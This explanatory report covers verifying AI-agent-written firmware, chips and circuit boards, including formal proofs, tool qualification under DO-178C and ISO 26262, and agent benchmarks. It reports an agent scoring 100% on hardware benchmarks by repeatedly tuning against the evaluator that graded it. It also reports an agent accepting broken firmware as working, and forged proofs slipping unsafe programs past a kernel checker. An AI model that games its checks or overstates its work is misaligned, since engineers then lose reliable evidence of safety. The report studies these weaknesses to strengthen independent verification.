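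This limitation affects much of the library project. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the verified libraries and found that the fuzz harnesses used an average of 22% of each library's functions. They had agents write broader harnesses, which allow any legal sequence of calls and use 89% of the functions. Nobody has proved these harnesses yet, and doing so will be harder because the proof has to cover everything that earlier calls could have left in memory. But fuzzing with them has already revealed new bugs. A company offered a "verified" library should therefore ask which theorem was proved.

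Part of a machine-checked proof may be missing, because proof languages let users mark a statement as "admitted", which tells the checker to assume it without proof. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) says that this happened in a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company with which Symbolic Software is in dispute. By its account, the formal specification computed a different function from the official standard, and the proof linking the code to that specification was only admitted. The project's status file nevertheless listed that part as verified. An acceptance gate can guard against this by having the checker list every assumption behind a proof and rejecting any that nobody has approved.

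### Bugs in the checker

Proof-carrying code also depends on a working checker. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after a built-in analysis finds them safe, but this analysis rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program may write some data into an 800-byte buffer and then write no more than fits in the remaining space. The kernel tracks the starting point and length of the second write separately. Since each could be as large as 800, it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

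Researchers have built systems that let the user supply a proof in such cases. In one, a checker of about 5,000 lines of C inside the kernel examines the proof. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in the checker. Some of its rules used false arithmetic, and some steps accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get an unsafe program into the kernel.

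They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. On a set of 1,891 proofs, it accepted every one that the old checker accepted and 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast.

The earlier checker was young and unverified, whereas experts have used and examined Rocq's core for decades, so the earlier checker's 13 bugs are weak evidence about Rocq's core. Still, a company shouldn't let the agent that writes the proofs also supply the checker. An aviation developer that relied on a checker might also have to qualify it as a tool.

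Even with Keel, people have to trust some components without proof, including the C compiler and the part of the kernel that determines what the user has to prove.

### The compiler, the processor and the clock

The original seL4 proof concerned C code, so a faulty compiler could still have produced a faulty kernel. The library and Signal projects avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. But such a proof covers only one compiled file, so anyone who compiles one of the 123 libraries for a different processor can't simply reuse the theorem.

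The proof also assumes that the real processor behaves like the mathematical model. OpenNET notes that the library project doesn't model programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program runs, or abnormal behaviour of real hardware.

The library theorems establish that a program ends normally, but not how soon. Keel's proof includes a limit on running time, but it only shows that the work grows in proportion to the size of the input, not how many milliseconds it takes.

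The charger's contract includes no timing requirement. Firmware that called `decide` once a minute would satisfy it and could leave an overheating cell charging for nearly 60 seconds. A proof of the 100 ms rule would need the interval between calls, the longest time the code can take on the charger's processor, and the time the electronics take to stop the current. The last has to come from measurement or the component makers' data.

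The contract also assumes that a snapped wire produces a reading below −30 °C. If a new circuit board changed that reading to −25 °C, the proof would remain valid, but the charger would keep charging after a wire snapped. Testing the charger with a cut wire would reveal the problem in a minute.

### Reading and testing a specification

People review a formal specification much as they review any other requirement, but the notation makes mistakes easier to miss. Succinct's reviewers found the work much easier when they placed each formal statement beside the English sentence it was meant to express. For the charger, a reviewer would see "too hot or signal lost" beside "r > 60 and r < −30".

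Tests can also expose errors in the mathematical description of a program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents translated functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and compared each translation with the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter, had passed both this testing and review by a second agent. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

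The Anthropic project made a similar comparison for its new Python interpreter. OpenNET reports that the new and standard interpreters gave the same results on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The differences, in roughly 850 programs, were all known edge cases.

A company can also run mutation analysis on the contract. If a mutant with a fault that matters still satisfies the contract, the contract is too weak. The table compares the contract with "and", the original contract, and a stricter one that also promises the result is "on" if r is from −30 to 60.

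| Version of `decide` | Contract with "and" | Original contract | Stricter contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| Limit of 65 °C | Satisfies it | Violates it | Violates it |
| Never stops charging | Satisfies it | Violates it | Violates it |
| Never charges | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Violates it |
| Stops at 60 °C instead of above 60 °C | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Violates it |

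The first contract accepts everything, which should alarm anyone who sees the results. The original contract protects people from fire but would accept a charger that never charges. The stricter contract is the best by this measure because it rejects all four faulty versions, but it also requires the charger to charge a cell at −20 °C, which would damage the cell. A battery engineer who read the second promise would probably notice this immediately, but neither the proof nor the mutants would reveal it.

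## Does the AI tool itself have to be qualified?

Every check on the charger's firmware depends on tools. A compiler can put a fault into a correct program, and a faulty coverage analyser can report that the tests ran a line they never reached. Regulators have long let companies either check everything a tool produces or show that the tool is reliable enough to justify less checking. The second option is called tool qualification.

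To be qualified under DO-178C, a tool must provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces (quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*). A tool that takes over a code review therefore has to be at least as dependable as the review, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

### When aviation requires qualification

A company has to qualify a tool when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies behind DO-178C, explains this rule. A typical aerospace project doesn't qualify its compiler, because tests of the compiled program also check the compiler's work. But if a code generator turns diagrams into source code and nobody compares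 the two, the company has to qualify the generator. DO-330, published alongside DO-178C in 2011, explains how to qualify a tool.

The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) both describe three criteria and five tool qualification levels (TQLs).

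| Criterion | What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool puts an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | The tool misses an error, and the company has used its results to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | The tool misses an error in the one check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

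Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 involves 76 objectives and is similar to developing Level A software. TQL-5 has 14 objectives and treats the tool as a black box, so the company doesn't need records of how the vendor built it.

The second criterion exists because DO-178C relies on several layers of checking. Suppose a static analyser checks whether the code follows the project's coding rules. If the company claims credit only for that check, the third criterion applies. If it also uses the results to drop some tests, it removes another layer of checking, so the second criterion applies and the tool needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B. The tool's developer must then describe every function and verify that the tool meets this description. Pothon points out that a company that can't get this information can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it has to keep the tests.

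### How car makers classify tools

Under ISO 26262, whether a tool must be qualified depends on two assessments. Itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains that the first, tool impact (TI), is whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-relevant error into the product or prevent the team from finding one. The second, tool error detection (TD), is how confident the team can be that it would prevent or notice such a fault. Together, they determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

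| Possible impact | High confidence in detection (TD1) | Medium confidence (TD2) | All other cases (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Could introduce or hide an error (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Only TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification. Arm, which supplies development tools, generally expects a compiler to fall under TCL3, a debugger under TCL2 and a text editor under TCL1. But Siemens notes that the level also depends on how the team uses the tool, and a car maker that tests the compiled program very thoroughly could argue for a lower level for its compiler. Whether the same tool needs qualification can also vary by industry, as aerospace projects often leave their compilers unqualified.

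The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool. The company can rely on experience with the tool in comparable projects, evaluate how its maker developed it, test the tool, or choose a tool whose maker followed a safety standard.

### Three tools for the charger

Suppose the charger's firmware has to meet Level A in an aircraft, and the company is also considering a version for cars. The company uses one agent to write code, another to review it, and a conventional program to measure test coverage. The table gives a plausible classification of these tools, though an authority or assessor might disagree with parts of it.

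| Tool | How the company uses it | DO-330 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Independent engineers verify all its code as they would a colleague's | No qualification | TCL1 |
| Coding agent | The company relies on the agent's own tests | TQL-1 | TCL3 |
| Reviewing agent | An engineer reviews all the code anyway | No qualification | TCL1 |
| Reviewing agent | It replaces the engineer's review | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on the later tests |
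| Reviewing agent | It replaces the review and some of the tests | TQL-4 | TCL3 |
| Coverage analyser | Engineers rely on its report but check a sample by hand | TQL-5 | TCL2 |

Qualification applies to a particular use of a tool in a particular project, so the same coding agent can need no qualification in one use and the most demanding level in another. A vendor can supply evidence, but a company can't settle the question by asking the vendor whether its agent is "qualified".

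The reviewing agent looks much easier to qualify than the coding agent, because it can't edit the firmware and might need to meet only 14 objectives. The difficulty is that it would still have to pass tests of what it is supposed to do.

### Why conventional tools can qualify

Qualifying the coverage analyser is fairly simple. The company writes down what it needs the analyser to do, such as measuring MC/DC, and runs it on small programs for which an engineer has worked out the answers by hand. The charger's main decision would be a good test case. If the company runs only the test that should start charging and the test with no cell connected, the analyser should report full decision coverage but show that only one of the three conditions has met MC/DC. The engineer can check this result without knowing how the analyser works.

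A code generator takes more effort to qualify because it can put errors into the product, but its job has clear limits. It accepts diagrams made from a fixed set of blocks, and its developer can specify the code it should produce for each block. For example, an "or" block with two inputs becomes an "or" expression with the same two inputs. The developer can test each block and many combinations of blocks, and can trace each translation rule to the part of the generator that implements it.

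Pothon explains that a tool's requirements must also identify the ways it could fail and define how it responds. For instance, if a diagram has an unconnected input, the generator might have to stop with an error message instead of guessing a value. A given version of the generator produces the same code from the same diagram every time, and a project can keep that version for years. Many vendors also sell the qualification records with their tools.

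The generator's task is also easier than the coding agent's because, before it runs, an engineer has decided that a reading below −30 °C counts as a lost signal and put that decision in the diagram. A coding agent may have to infer that rule from a sentence in English.

### Why language models are hard to qualify

Nobody can write comparable requirements for a general coding agent. A requirement such as "produces correct firmware from any specification" is so broad that a tester has almost nothing definite to check. Even a narrower one, such as "produces correct sensor code for this processor", covers an enormous range of possible requests.

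TQL-1 would also require records that connect the tool's requirements to its design and code. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that engineers can't trace a neural network's weights (the numbers set during training) to higher-level requirements. The roadmap discusses networks inside aircraft, but a tool built on a neural network would have the same problem.

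The reviewing agent avoids that obstacle at TQL-5, where its internal design doesn't matter, but the company still has to define what the agent is required to do. If the agent must report every place where the firmware departs from its requirements, it fails when it finds only 180 of 200 planted faults. If the company lowers the requirement to finding 90% of faults, the agent passes, but its approval no longer shows that this particular firmware complies.

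The tests are harder to interpret when output varies, since the agent may find a fault in one run and miss it in the next. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a workshop talk from the embedded-software company Wind River, Charrier (2026) contrasts these probabilistic results with the predictability that qualification assumes. Charrier also asks how anyone could estimate an AI tool's false positives and false negatives, or explain how the tool reached a decision.

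A company could make the results more repeatable by running a downloaded model on its own computers with fixed settings, but a tool can repeat the same mistake every time. Slightly rewording a request might also produce quite different code, even when the engineer means the same thing.

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. A company could keep the same model for the length of an aircraft project, but it would miss several years of improvements, and a vendor that hosts the model may withdraw it.

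Experience in use, the first of the four ISO 26262 methods, is little help for qualifying an AI agent. Analog Devices explains that this method requires evidence from using the tool for the same purpose and in comparable ways. An agent's record on web applications would count for little, as would the record of a version its vendor has since replaced.

### EASA's position in 2026

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) said that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organisation that relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

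DO-330 already offered largely the same choice, and the paper applies it explicitly to AI. The paper isn't a regulation, and it leaves room for different rules in different parts of aviation. But it gives a company a sensible basis for using an unqualified coding agent, provided that the company does verify the agent's output both "fully" and "independently".

Under DO-178C, "fully" most naturally means that the company meets every verification objective that would apply if a person had written the code. It can't mean testing every possible input, since nobody does that for code written by people either. Reading a tenth of the agent's changes and finding no problems wouldn't be enough. "Independently" means the company can't accept the code based on the coding agent's own tests.

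This position limits how much money an agent can save. The company may get its firmware in an afternoon, but it still has to pay for all the reviews, tests and coverage analysis. If it cuts back on those, the agent itself may have to be qualified.

Charrier says, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". That is reasonable only if the person has the time and information to check the work. EASA warns that, for AI systems in general, simply adding a human to the loop is not enough.

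### Rules in preparation

Most of the aviation rules now being prepared concern AI inside aircraft or air traffic systems, not AI that writes ordinary code. In June 2026, EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed only the proposed version.

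EASA is also working on formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard ED-324, which the US-based body SAE calls ARP6983, covers the development and certification of aeronautical products that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. An earlier version of the EUROCAE working group's page gave the end of 2025 as the publication target, but the current EUROCAE page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Even after publication, the standard may offer little help to a company whose only AI is an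 agent that writes C code.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification on functional safety and AI, is more relevant. Its first part covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *AI-based Tooling*, from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, adds that the draft has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A company can use the draft annex for planning but can't yet count on an assessor to accept it.

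The FAA roadmap doesn't set qualification rules for generative tools, but it holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It also makes research on language models for software development, testing and traceability a high priority. It suggests that the models might eventually do this work with more assurance than people, but warns that they can invent material or fail to meet some criteria.

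In the United States, medical device makers have long had to validate software they use in production or in their quality systems. That requirement is broad enough to cover many uses of coding agents, but it predates them and includes no method for validating them.

### Moving the question to the checker

The company could leave the coding agent unqualified and have a second agent verify everything it writes. But if the second agent replaces checks that DO-178C requires, the company is relying on that agent's output, so the second agent needs to be qualified instead. Adding a third agent to check the second would only move that need to the third.

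With conventional tools, this chain ends quickly. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that a tool used only to check another tool needs qualification to TQL-5 at most, and a tool used in qualifying a TQL-5 tool needs none. Eventually a person compares a simple tool's output with a known answer, as with the coverage analyser.

A checker that can't edit the firmware would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results justify dropping other work, whereas the coding agent would need TQL-1. The company could also change its coding agent every month without requalifying the checker. These are strong reasons to qualify small deterministic checkers and leave the agents unqualified.

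*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes a guarantee for engineering checks in general that resembles the one proof-carrying code gives for programs. The guarantee depends on the checker being sound. A checker that rejects some good work is inefficient, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Tan tried the approach on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An AI-written program produced the spar's geometry and passed all 23 automatic geometry checks on the first attempt, but those checks didn't cover the stress calculation. Established tools then calculated the stresses, which looked acceptable. For some criteria, though, there wasn't enough evidence that a finer calculation grid would give the same answer, so those criteria went to an engineer instead of receiving a pass.

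### When the checker isn't small

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) tested a more ambitious arrangement on controllers for a ground robot, a safety governor and a chemical detector. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each controller in Java. Software then translated the code into three mathematical models, and a different verification tool checked each one. None of the 30 programs written in a single attempt passed every check. When Claude could revise its code using the verifiers' reports, all 15 runs passed within three rounds.

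In a further 15 runs, the model received feedback only on whether the code compiled and could be translated. All 15 final programs failed at least one verifier. Eight failed only one, so a company that had left out that verifier would have accepted a faulty program.

The verifiers can check only the output of the translation. An early version of the translation software produced statements as empty as the charger's contract with "and". The verifiers accepted them, including an invariant (a condition that must always hold) that was just the word "True". The researchers rewrote the translation and added an audit for empty statements, but they acknowledge that nobody has qualified the chain or shown that the models mean the same as the Java code. They present the results as evidence for an engineer to examine.

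Conventional checkers can also change too fast to qualify easily. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that uses mathematical analysis to look for errors in programs, says that each release with new capabilities may need requalification. A company would do better to stay on one version of a small checker with a narrow job than to keep adopting the newest version of a large one. Even a small checker needs careful examination, since Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in about 5,000 lines of proof-checking code.

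### The case for partial credit

Small checkers can't do a lot of the important work. For example, a coverage analyser or proof checker won't flag that the specification doesn't say whether the charger should restart by itself after losing the signal. Sion and April's AI verifiers often flagged gaps in the specification, and giving these reviews no credit at all might discourage companies from paying for them.

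Requiring qualification for a reviewing agent can also be a double standard, because a company doesn't normally have to measure how many faults its human reviewers miss before relying on them. If qualification requires only as much confidence in the tool as in the process it replaces, an agent that reliably beats qualified engineers on the same work should receive some credit. But comparing average detection rates isn't enough. An agent that finds more faults than an engineer may still miss the ones the coding agent tends to make, because the two models can share blind spots.

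The company can grant the reviewing agent partial credit by measuring it on recurring work. Suppose the company regularly adapts its firmware to new battery cells. The agent approves or rejects each adaptation, and engineers then thoroughly check the ones it approved. If the cases are independent, the same calculation applies as for failure-free hours of testing, with approved adaptations in place of hours.

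With 299 approved adaptations and no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that at most 1% of approvals are bad. Tan calculates that lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 approvals with no bad ones. If the agent approves only 60% of the adaptations it reviews, it must review about 500 to produce 299 approvals. A single bad approval would raise the number of approvals needed for the 1% limit from 299 to about 470.

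The result applies only to similar work and to the version of the coding agent that produced the sample. The company would have to measure again if it adopted a new version or changed the reviewing agent. It also has to use the reviewer the same way it did during the measurements. If engineers collected the sample from first attempts, but the coding agent is now allowed to revise its work until the reviewer approves, more bad adaptations could get through.

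This method doesn't suit the original shut-off firmware, because the company writes it once and there are no similar jobs to sample. A 1% limit would also be far too weak for software that could cause a fire. Partial credit makes more sense for frequent, low-risk changes, where the company might let engineers read a sample of the approved work instead of all of it.

For the shut-off firmware, the company can still use the agent's objections. A rejection could stop the release until an engineer has investigated the objection. The company would still do every required check even if the agent approved the firmware. Because the company claims no credit for the approvals, the agent needs no qualification under DO-330.

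*Generation and Verification* (2026) suggests that developers may welcome this kind of help. In a pilot at the car-parts company AUMOVIO, the checking function was the most-used part of an AI coding assistant, and developers also ran it on their own existing code. They didn't fully trust its output, even though it scored well.

An approval that carries no official credit can still influence the engineer who sees it. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners rely too much on automated advice, and that training alone doesn't prevent this. The company should therefore have the engineer review the shut-off code and record a decision before opening the agent's review.

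## What changes when the artefact is a circuit, a chip or firmware?

A software team that merges a bad change can often undo it within minutes. A company that has ordered 10,000 faulty circuit boards has to scrap them or pay people to rework them by hand. Mistakes in chips cost far more. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI system that designs chips, says that one tape-out, sending a finished design for manufacture, can cost tens of millions of dollars. A fault found afterwards can mean paying for new masks, the patterned plates that print the circuit onto silicon. These costs are partly why verification often accounts for an estimated half or more of the spending on a chip.

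Firmware can also pass every software check and be wrong for the board it runs on. Suppose the factory installs the old firmware on the charger's new board, which has the temperature sensor on the processor's fifth input instead of its third. The code hasn't changed, so it still compiles and passes its unit tests. But it still reads the third input, which now has nothing attached and can drift to almost any voltage, including one the firmware interprets as 25 °C. Koch lists inverted signals, wrongly scaled sensor readings and the wrong memory layout among the other mistakes a compiler will accept.

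### The evidence for a chip

Suppose the company moves the charger's shut-off logic into a small custom chip. Engineers describe most digital chips in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. Tools turn this code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout for the factory.

Simulation usually comes first. A testbench, the hardware equivalent of a test suite, feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares its outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that computes the right answers. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVE*, point out that a specification may let the number of clock ticks a design takes to respond vary. A testbench that compares outputs tick by tick would reject a correct design for being slower than the model, even if it was also smaller and cheaper. Their system instead matches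 each output to the input that produced it.

Simulation covers only the inputs someone tries. In formal property checking, an engineer writes a rule, such as "the current goes off within three clock ticks of a high reading", and a tool searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. The tool can sometimes prove the rule for all time, but on larger designs it may check only the first few hundred ticks. That would be too short to reach the point where a 16-bit millisecond timer returns to zero, which happens after about 65 seconds, or 65 million ticks of a clock running at one million ticks per second.

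Formal equivalence checking compares two versions of the design, usually the RTL code and the gates a tool made from it, and proves that they behave the same for every input. This guards against faults in the conversion. It can't reveal that the agent wrote 65 °C instead of 60 °C, because the gates will have the same wrong limit.

Timing analysis checks whether signals travel through the gates at the right speed. On each tick, a storage element releases a value, which passes through some gates and has to reach the next storage element slightly before the following tick. For a clock period T,

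release delay + longest gate delay + set-up time ≤ T

A chip running at 1.5 GHz has a period of 667 picoseconds. If the three delays are 50, 600 and 40 picoseconds, the signal needs 690 and arrives too late. An ordinary RTL simulation wouldn't show this because it ignores gate delays. The company could still sell the chip at 1.4 GHz, where the period is 714 picoseconds. But a signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next element is still storing. To prevent this,

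release delay + shortest gate delay ≥ hold time

The clock period doesn't appear in this condition, so running the finished chip more slowly won't fix a violation. Timing tools check both conditions on every path, at several temperatures and supply voltages.

### How aviation treats hardware

DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for airborne electronic hardware, dates from 2000, and the FAA recognised it in 2005. It uses the same levels, A to E, and the developer must also commit to a plan, trace the design to requirements and verify the result. At the upper levels, someone other than the designer verifies it. The developer gives the authority a certification plan, a verification plan, a drawing that identifies the exact hardware, and a final summary.

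DO-254 classes a hardware item as simple if tests and analysis together can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions, and as complex otherwise. A cut-off circuit with three on/off inputs and no memory has eight input combinations, so a tester can try them all. If the designer adds a filter that averages the last eight readings, each a number from 0 to 4,095, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. The circuit is then probably complex, and the developer also needs evidence about the design process.

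A simple item needs much less paperwork, but its tests still have to be thorough. At Levels A and B, the developer confirms that the tests exercised every connection inside the device. At Level C, trying every combination of inputs is enough, and at Level D the developer may test the device as part of a larger system. A company that uses agents therefore has a good reason to keep a safety cut-off simple, because who or what designed a circuit matters much less when somebody can test it completely.

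The FAA and EASA have differed over whole circuit boards. An FAA report concluded that boards are not complex enough to need the full process and that testing them is enough. EASA has asked for a structured process for boards too.

### How well agents design and verify chips

In 2025, agents seemed far from able to do this work. Koch cites two benchmarks from that year. The models solved none of RealBench's system-level design tasks on the first attempt, and FIXME argued that the field had neglected verification.

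Design has improved quickly since then. Wu and colleagues gave models tools to write, test and revise their own designs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95.7% to 99.4% of the tasks in three established benchmarks, and 85.0% of 60 new tasks based on more realistic workloads. The Design Conductor system produced a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux. This took about 12 hours, according to the follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which also reports that the system had a limited understanding of timing and needed a very precise specification. The newer version designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

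*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) reports that an agent reached 100% on several design benchmarks, but these scores deserve less weight because they come from the same checks that guided the agent's edits. In each round, the agent edited the design, ran the benchmark's evaluator and kept any version that passed. On one set of tasks that involve reusing existing modules, its score rose from 9.1% to 100% over 14 rounds. A company would want results from hidden tests before it paid for the masks used to make the chip.

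Verification is further behind. In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build complete testbenches for 95 hardware designs. The agents could run each design but not read its code. The researchers then ran each testbench on the correct design and on ten faulty versions, and compared the testbench's reference model with the real outputs. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex got the best result.

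| Condition | Tasks that met it, of 95 |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 |
| It accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Its reference model is exactly right | 67 |
| It detects all ten faults | 53 |
| It reaches 90% on all four coverage measures | 35 |
| All of these | 20 |

The job is further from done than it looks from the first two rows alone. On average the testbenches detected 86% of the faults, and detecting the rest often required a particular contrast between inputs. In one task, the testbench held each input to a serial port steady for 64 clock ticks, so a faulty design that read the value from the previous tick gave the same results as a correct one.

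The overall score of 21% probably understates what these agents could do in a company. They worked without the coverage reports that a verification engineer would use to find gaps. The requirement to detect every fault is also strict, though a chip company has good reason to be strict.

Agents have also started to do physical layout. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked layouts against manufacturing rules, then simulated the circuit again with the unwanted electrical effects of its wiring included. Agents' average scores on the public tasks ranged from 4 to 80 out of 100. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) found a large gap between 11 models' knowledge of physical design and their ability to carry it out with the tools.

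### The evidence for a circuit board

A circuit board starts as a schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between them. An electrical rule check looks for mistakes such as a power pin with no connection or two outputs driving the same wire. Once somebody has arranged the components and drawn the copper tracks, a design rule check looks for tracks that are too thin or too close together for the factory to make reliably.

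A dangerous charger can pass both checks. The thermistor forms a circuit with a fixed resistor, and the processor works out the temperature from the voltage between them. Suppose the firmware assumes a 10 kΩ resistor, but the agent put a 4.7 kΩ one in the schematic. Every pin is properly connected and every track is wide enough, but with a common type of thermistor, the reading won't reach 60 °C until the cell is at about 83 °C.

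Simulating the sensor circuit and comparing the result with the firmware's assumption might catch this error. Simulation is less help with choosing and connecting the parts. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual simulators start from a list of connections and take it as given. They can't show whether the designer chose a suitable chip or used the pin order of the package that the company will buy. The component records cover this with the exact part numbers, datasheets, suppliers and footprints (the patterns of copper pads to which the parts attach).

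Thermal analysis estimates how hot the components get. In a simple charger that runs from 5 V, the charging chip turns the voltage it doesn't pass to the cell into heat:

heat = (5 V − cell voltage) × current

At 1 A and a cell voltage of 3.7 V, this is 1.3 W. If the chip warms by 50 °C per watt, it reaches 105 °C in a 40 °C room. A nearly empty cell at 3.0 V raises the heat to 2 W and the chip's temperature to 140 °C, which is above the limit for many chips. An agent that analysed only the typical voltage of 3.7 V would report an acceptable temperature.

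An electrical engineer then reviews the whole design. In Koch's scheme, a reviewer approves the exact package of files that goes to the factory, including the parts list and the drilling data. Approving the schematic alone isn't enough, because somebody can still make a mistake when turning it into a layout.

### What pcbGPT gets wrong

King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026), in *pcbGPT*, tested a system that turns a written request into a schematic. It looks up real components, reads their datasheets, runs an electrical rule check and has a second agent review the design. They gave it 20 tasks, with four models making five attempts at each, and compared the results with reference circuits. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, matched the reference in 90% of its attempts overall and 72% on the hard tasks.

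One of the medium tasks was a USB-C charger for a lithium-ion cell. GPT-5.3-Codex got it right in all five attempts. The other three models failed in seven of 15 attempts. In five of those failures, part of the circuit had the wrong structure, such as a reversed connection.

A human expert judged 115 of the 400 circuits not to work. Of these, 59% had a missing, unnecessary or wrong supporting part, 40% had wrong connections between sections, and 34% had a part with the wrong value, like the charger's 4.7 kΩ resistor. Many of the faulty circuits were nearly right. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's circuits had an average similarity to the reference that rounds to 100%, even though more than a quarter didn't match it. A reviewer therefore has to check a schematic carefully even when it looks almost identical to a good one. King and colleagues describe the output as a useful first draft that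 still needs expert review, which fits these results.

Zou and colleagues replaced the reference circuits with a fixed set of rules about pins, power and common circuit structures. An open model with 31 billion parameters satisfied the rules on 81.3% of one set of tasks when it could revise its work using the error reports. They treat this test as one early step, before the normal rule checks, a comparison with reference designs and sign-off by a review board.

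Agents can draw the copper tracks too. *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) reports that its agent finished 94.9%, 100% and 40% of the boards in three sets of real designs without a rule violation. Even a fully connected board could be wrong, because the agent sometimes overlooked differential pairs. A differential pair is two tracks that carry opposite versions of one fast signal and have to run close together with matching lengths. The design rule check enforces that requirement only if someone has entered it as a rule.

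### From a firmware build to real hardware

The evidence for firmware starts with a build for the exact board revision. Koch's records include the compiler settings, the memory layout and a map of which processor pin connects to which component. An engineer can compare that map with the schematic before running anything.

The firmware can then run in an emulator, a program that imitates the processor on an ordinary computer. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined emulators with simulated sensors, displays and radio links, and gave eight models 598 firmware tasks. When the models had only a compiler, 99.7% of their firmware compiled, but 19.9% of the compiled firmware failed the hidden tests.

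One task used a sensor that measures either ultraviolet or visible light. The agent set a control bit wrongly, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the firmware always reported zero. Zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors, so the agent treated the firmware as working. It found the mistake when it was able to set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero.

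The overall results followed the same pattern. Letting agents read what their firmware printed raised the pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%, because they broke almost as many programs as they fixed. Letting them change the inputs and inspect the simulated parts raised it to 89.1%. In 43% of the remaining failures, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in the simulator's output. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs, which for the charger would mean never simulating a snapped wire.

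Zhao and colleagues also ran 60 of the firmware files on real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the emulator. The other file read only two of a compass chip's three axes. According to the datasheet, the chip holds its old reading until the firmware has read all three, so the compass froze in the emulator. The real board had a compatible copy of the chip that doesn't hold old readings this way, so the faulty firmware seemed to work. A company that tested with the copy and later bought the original chip would ship a broken compass, so the test record should name the exact part.

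The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real controller runs against simulated surroundings. For the charger, a test rig would connect the real board to a power supply that imitates a cell and an adjustable resistor that imitates the thermistor. The rig could suddenly change the resistance to the thermistor's value at 61 °C, or disconnect the resistor to imitate a snapped wire, and time how long the current takes to stop. It could run thousands of these tests overnight without overheating a real cell. Some tests would still need real cells, because the rig can't show whether the thermistor stays pressed against the cell.

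A cheaper version of this test simulates the controller as well. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) describes an emulated controller connected to five simulated systems, which respond to its commands as real equipment would. This lets agents make mistakes safely before anyone connects hardware.

### Agents at the test bench

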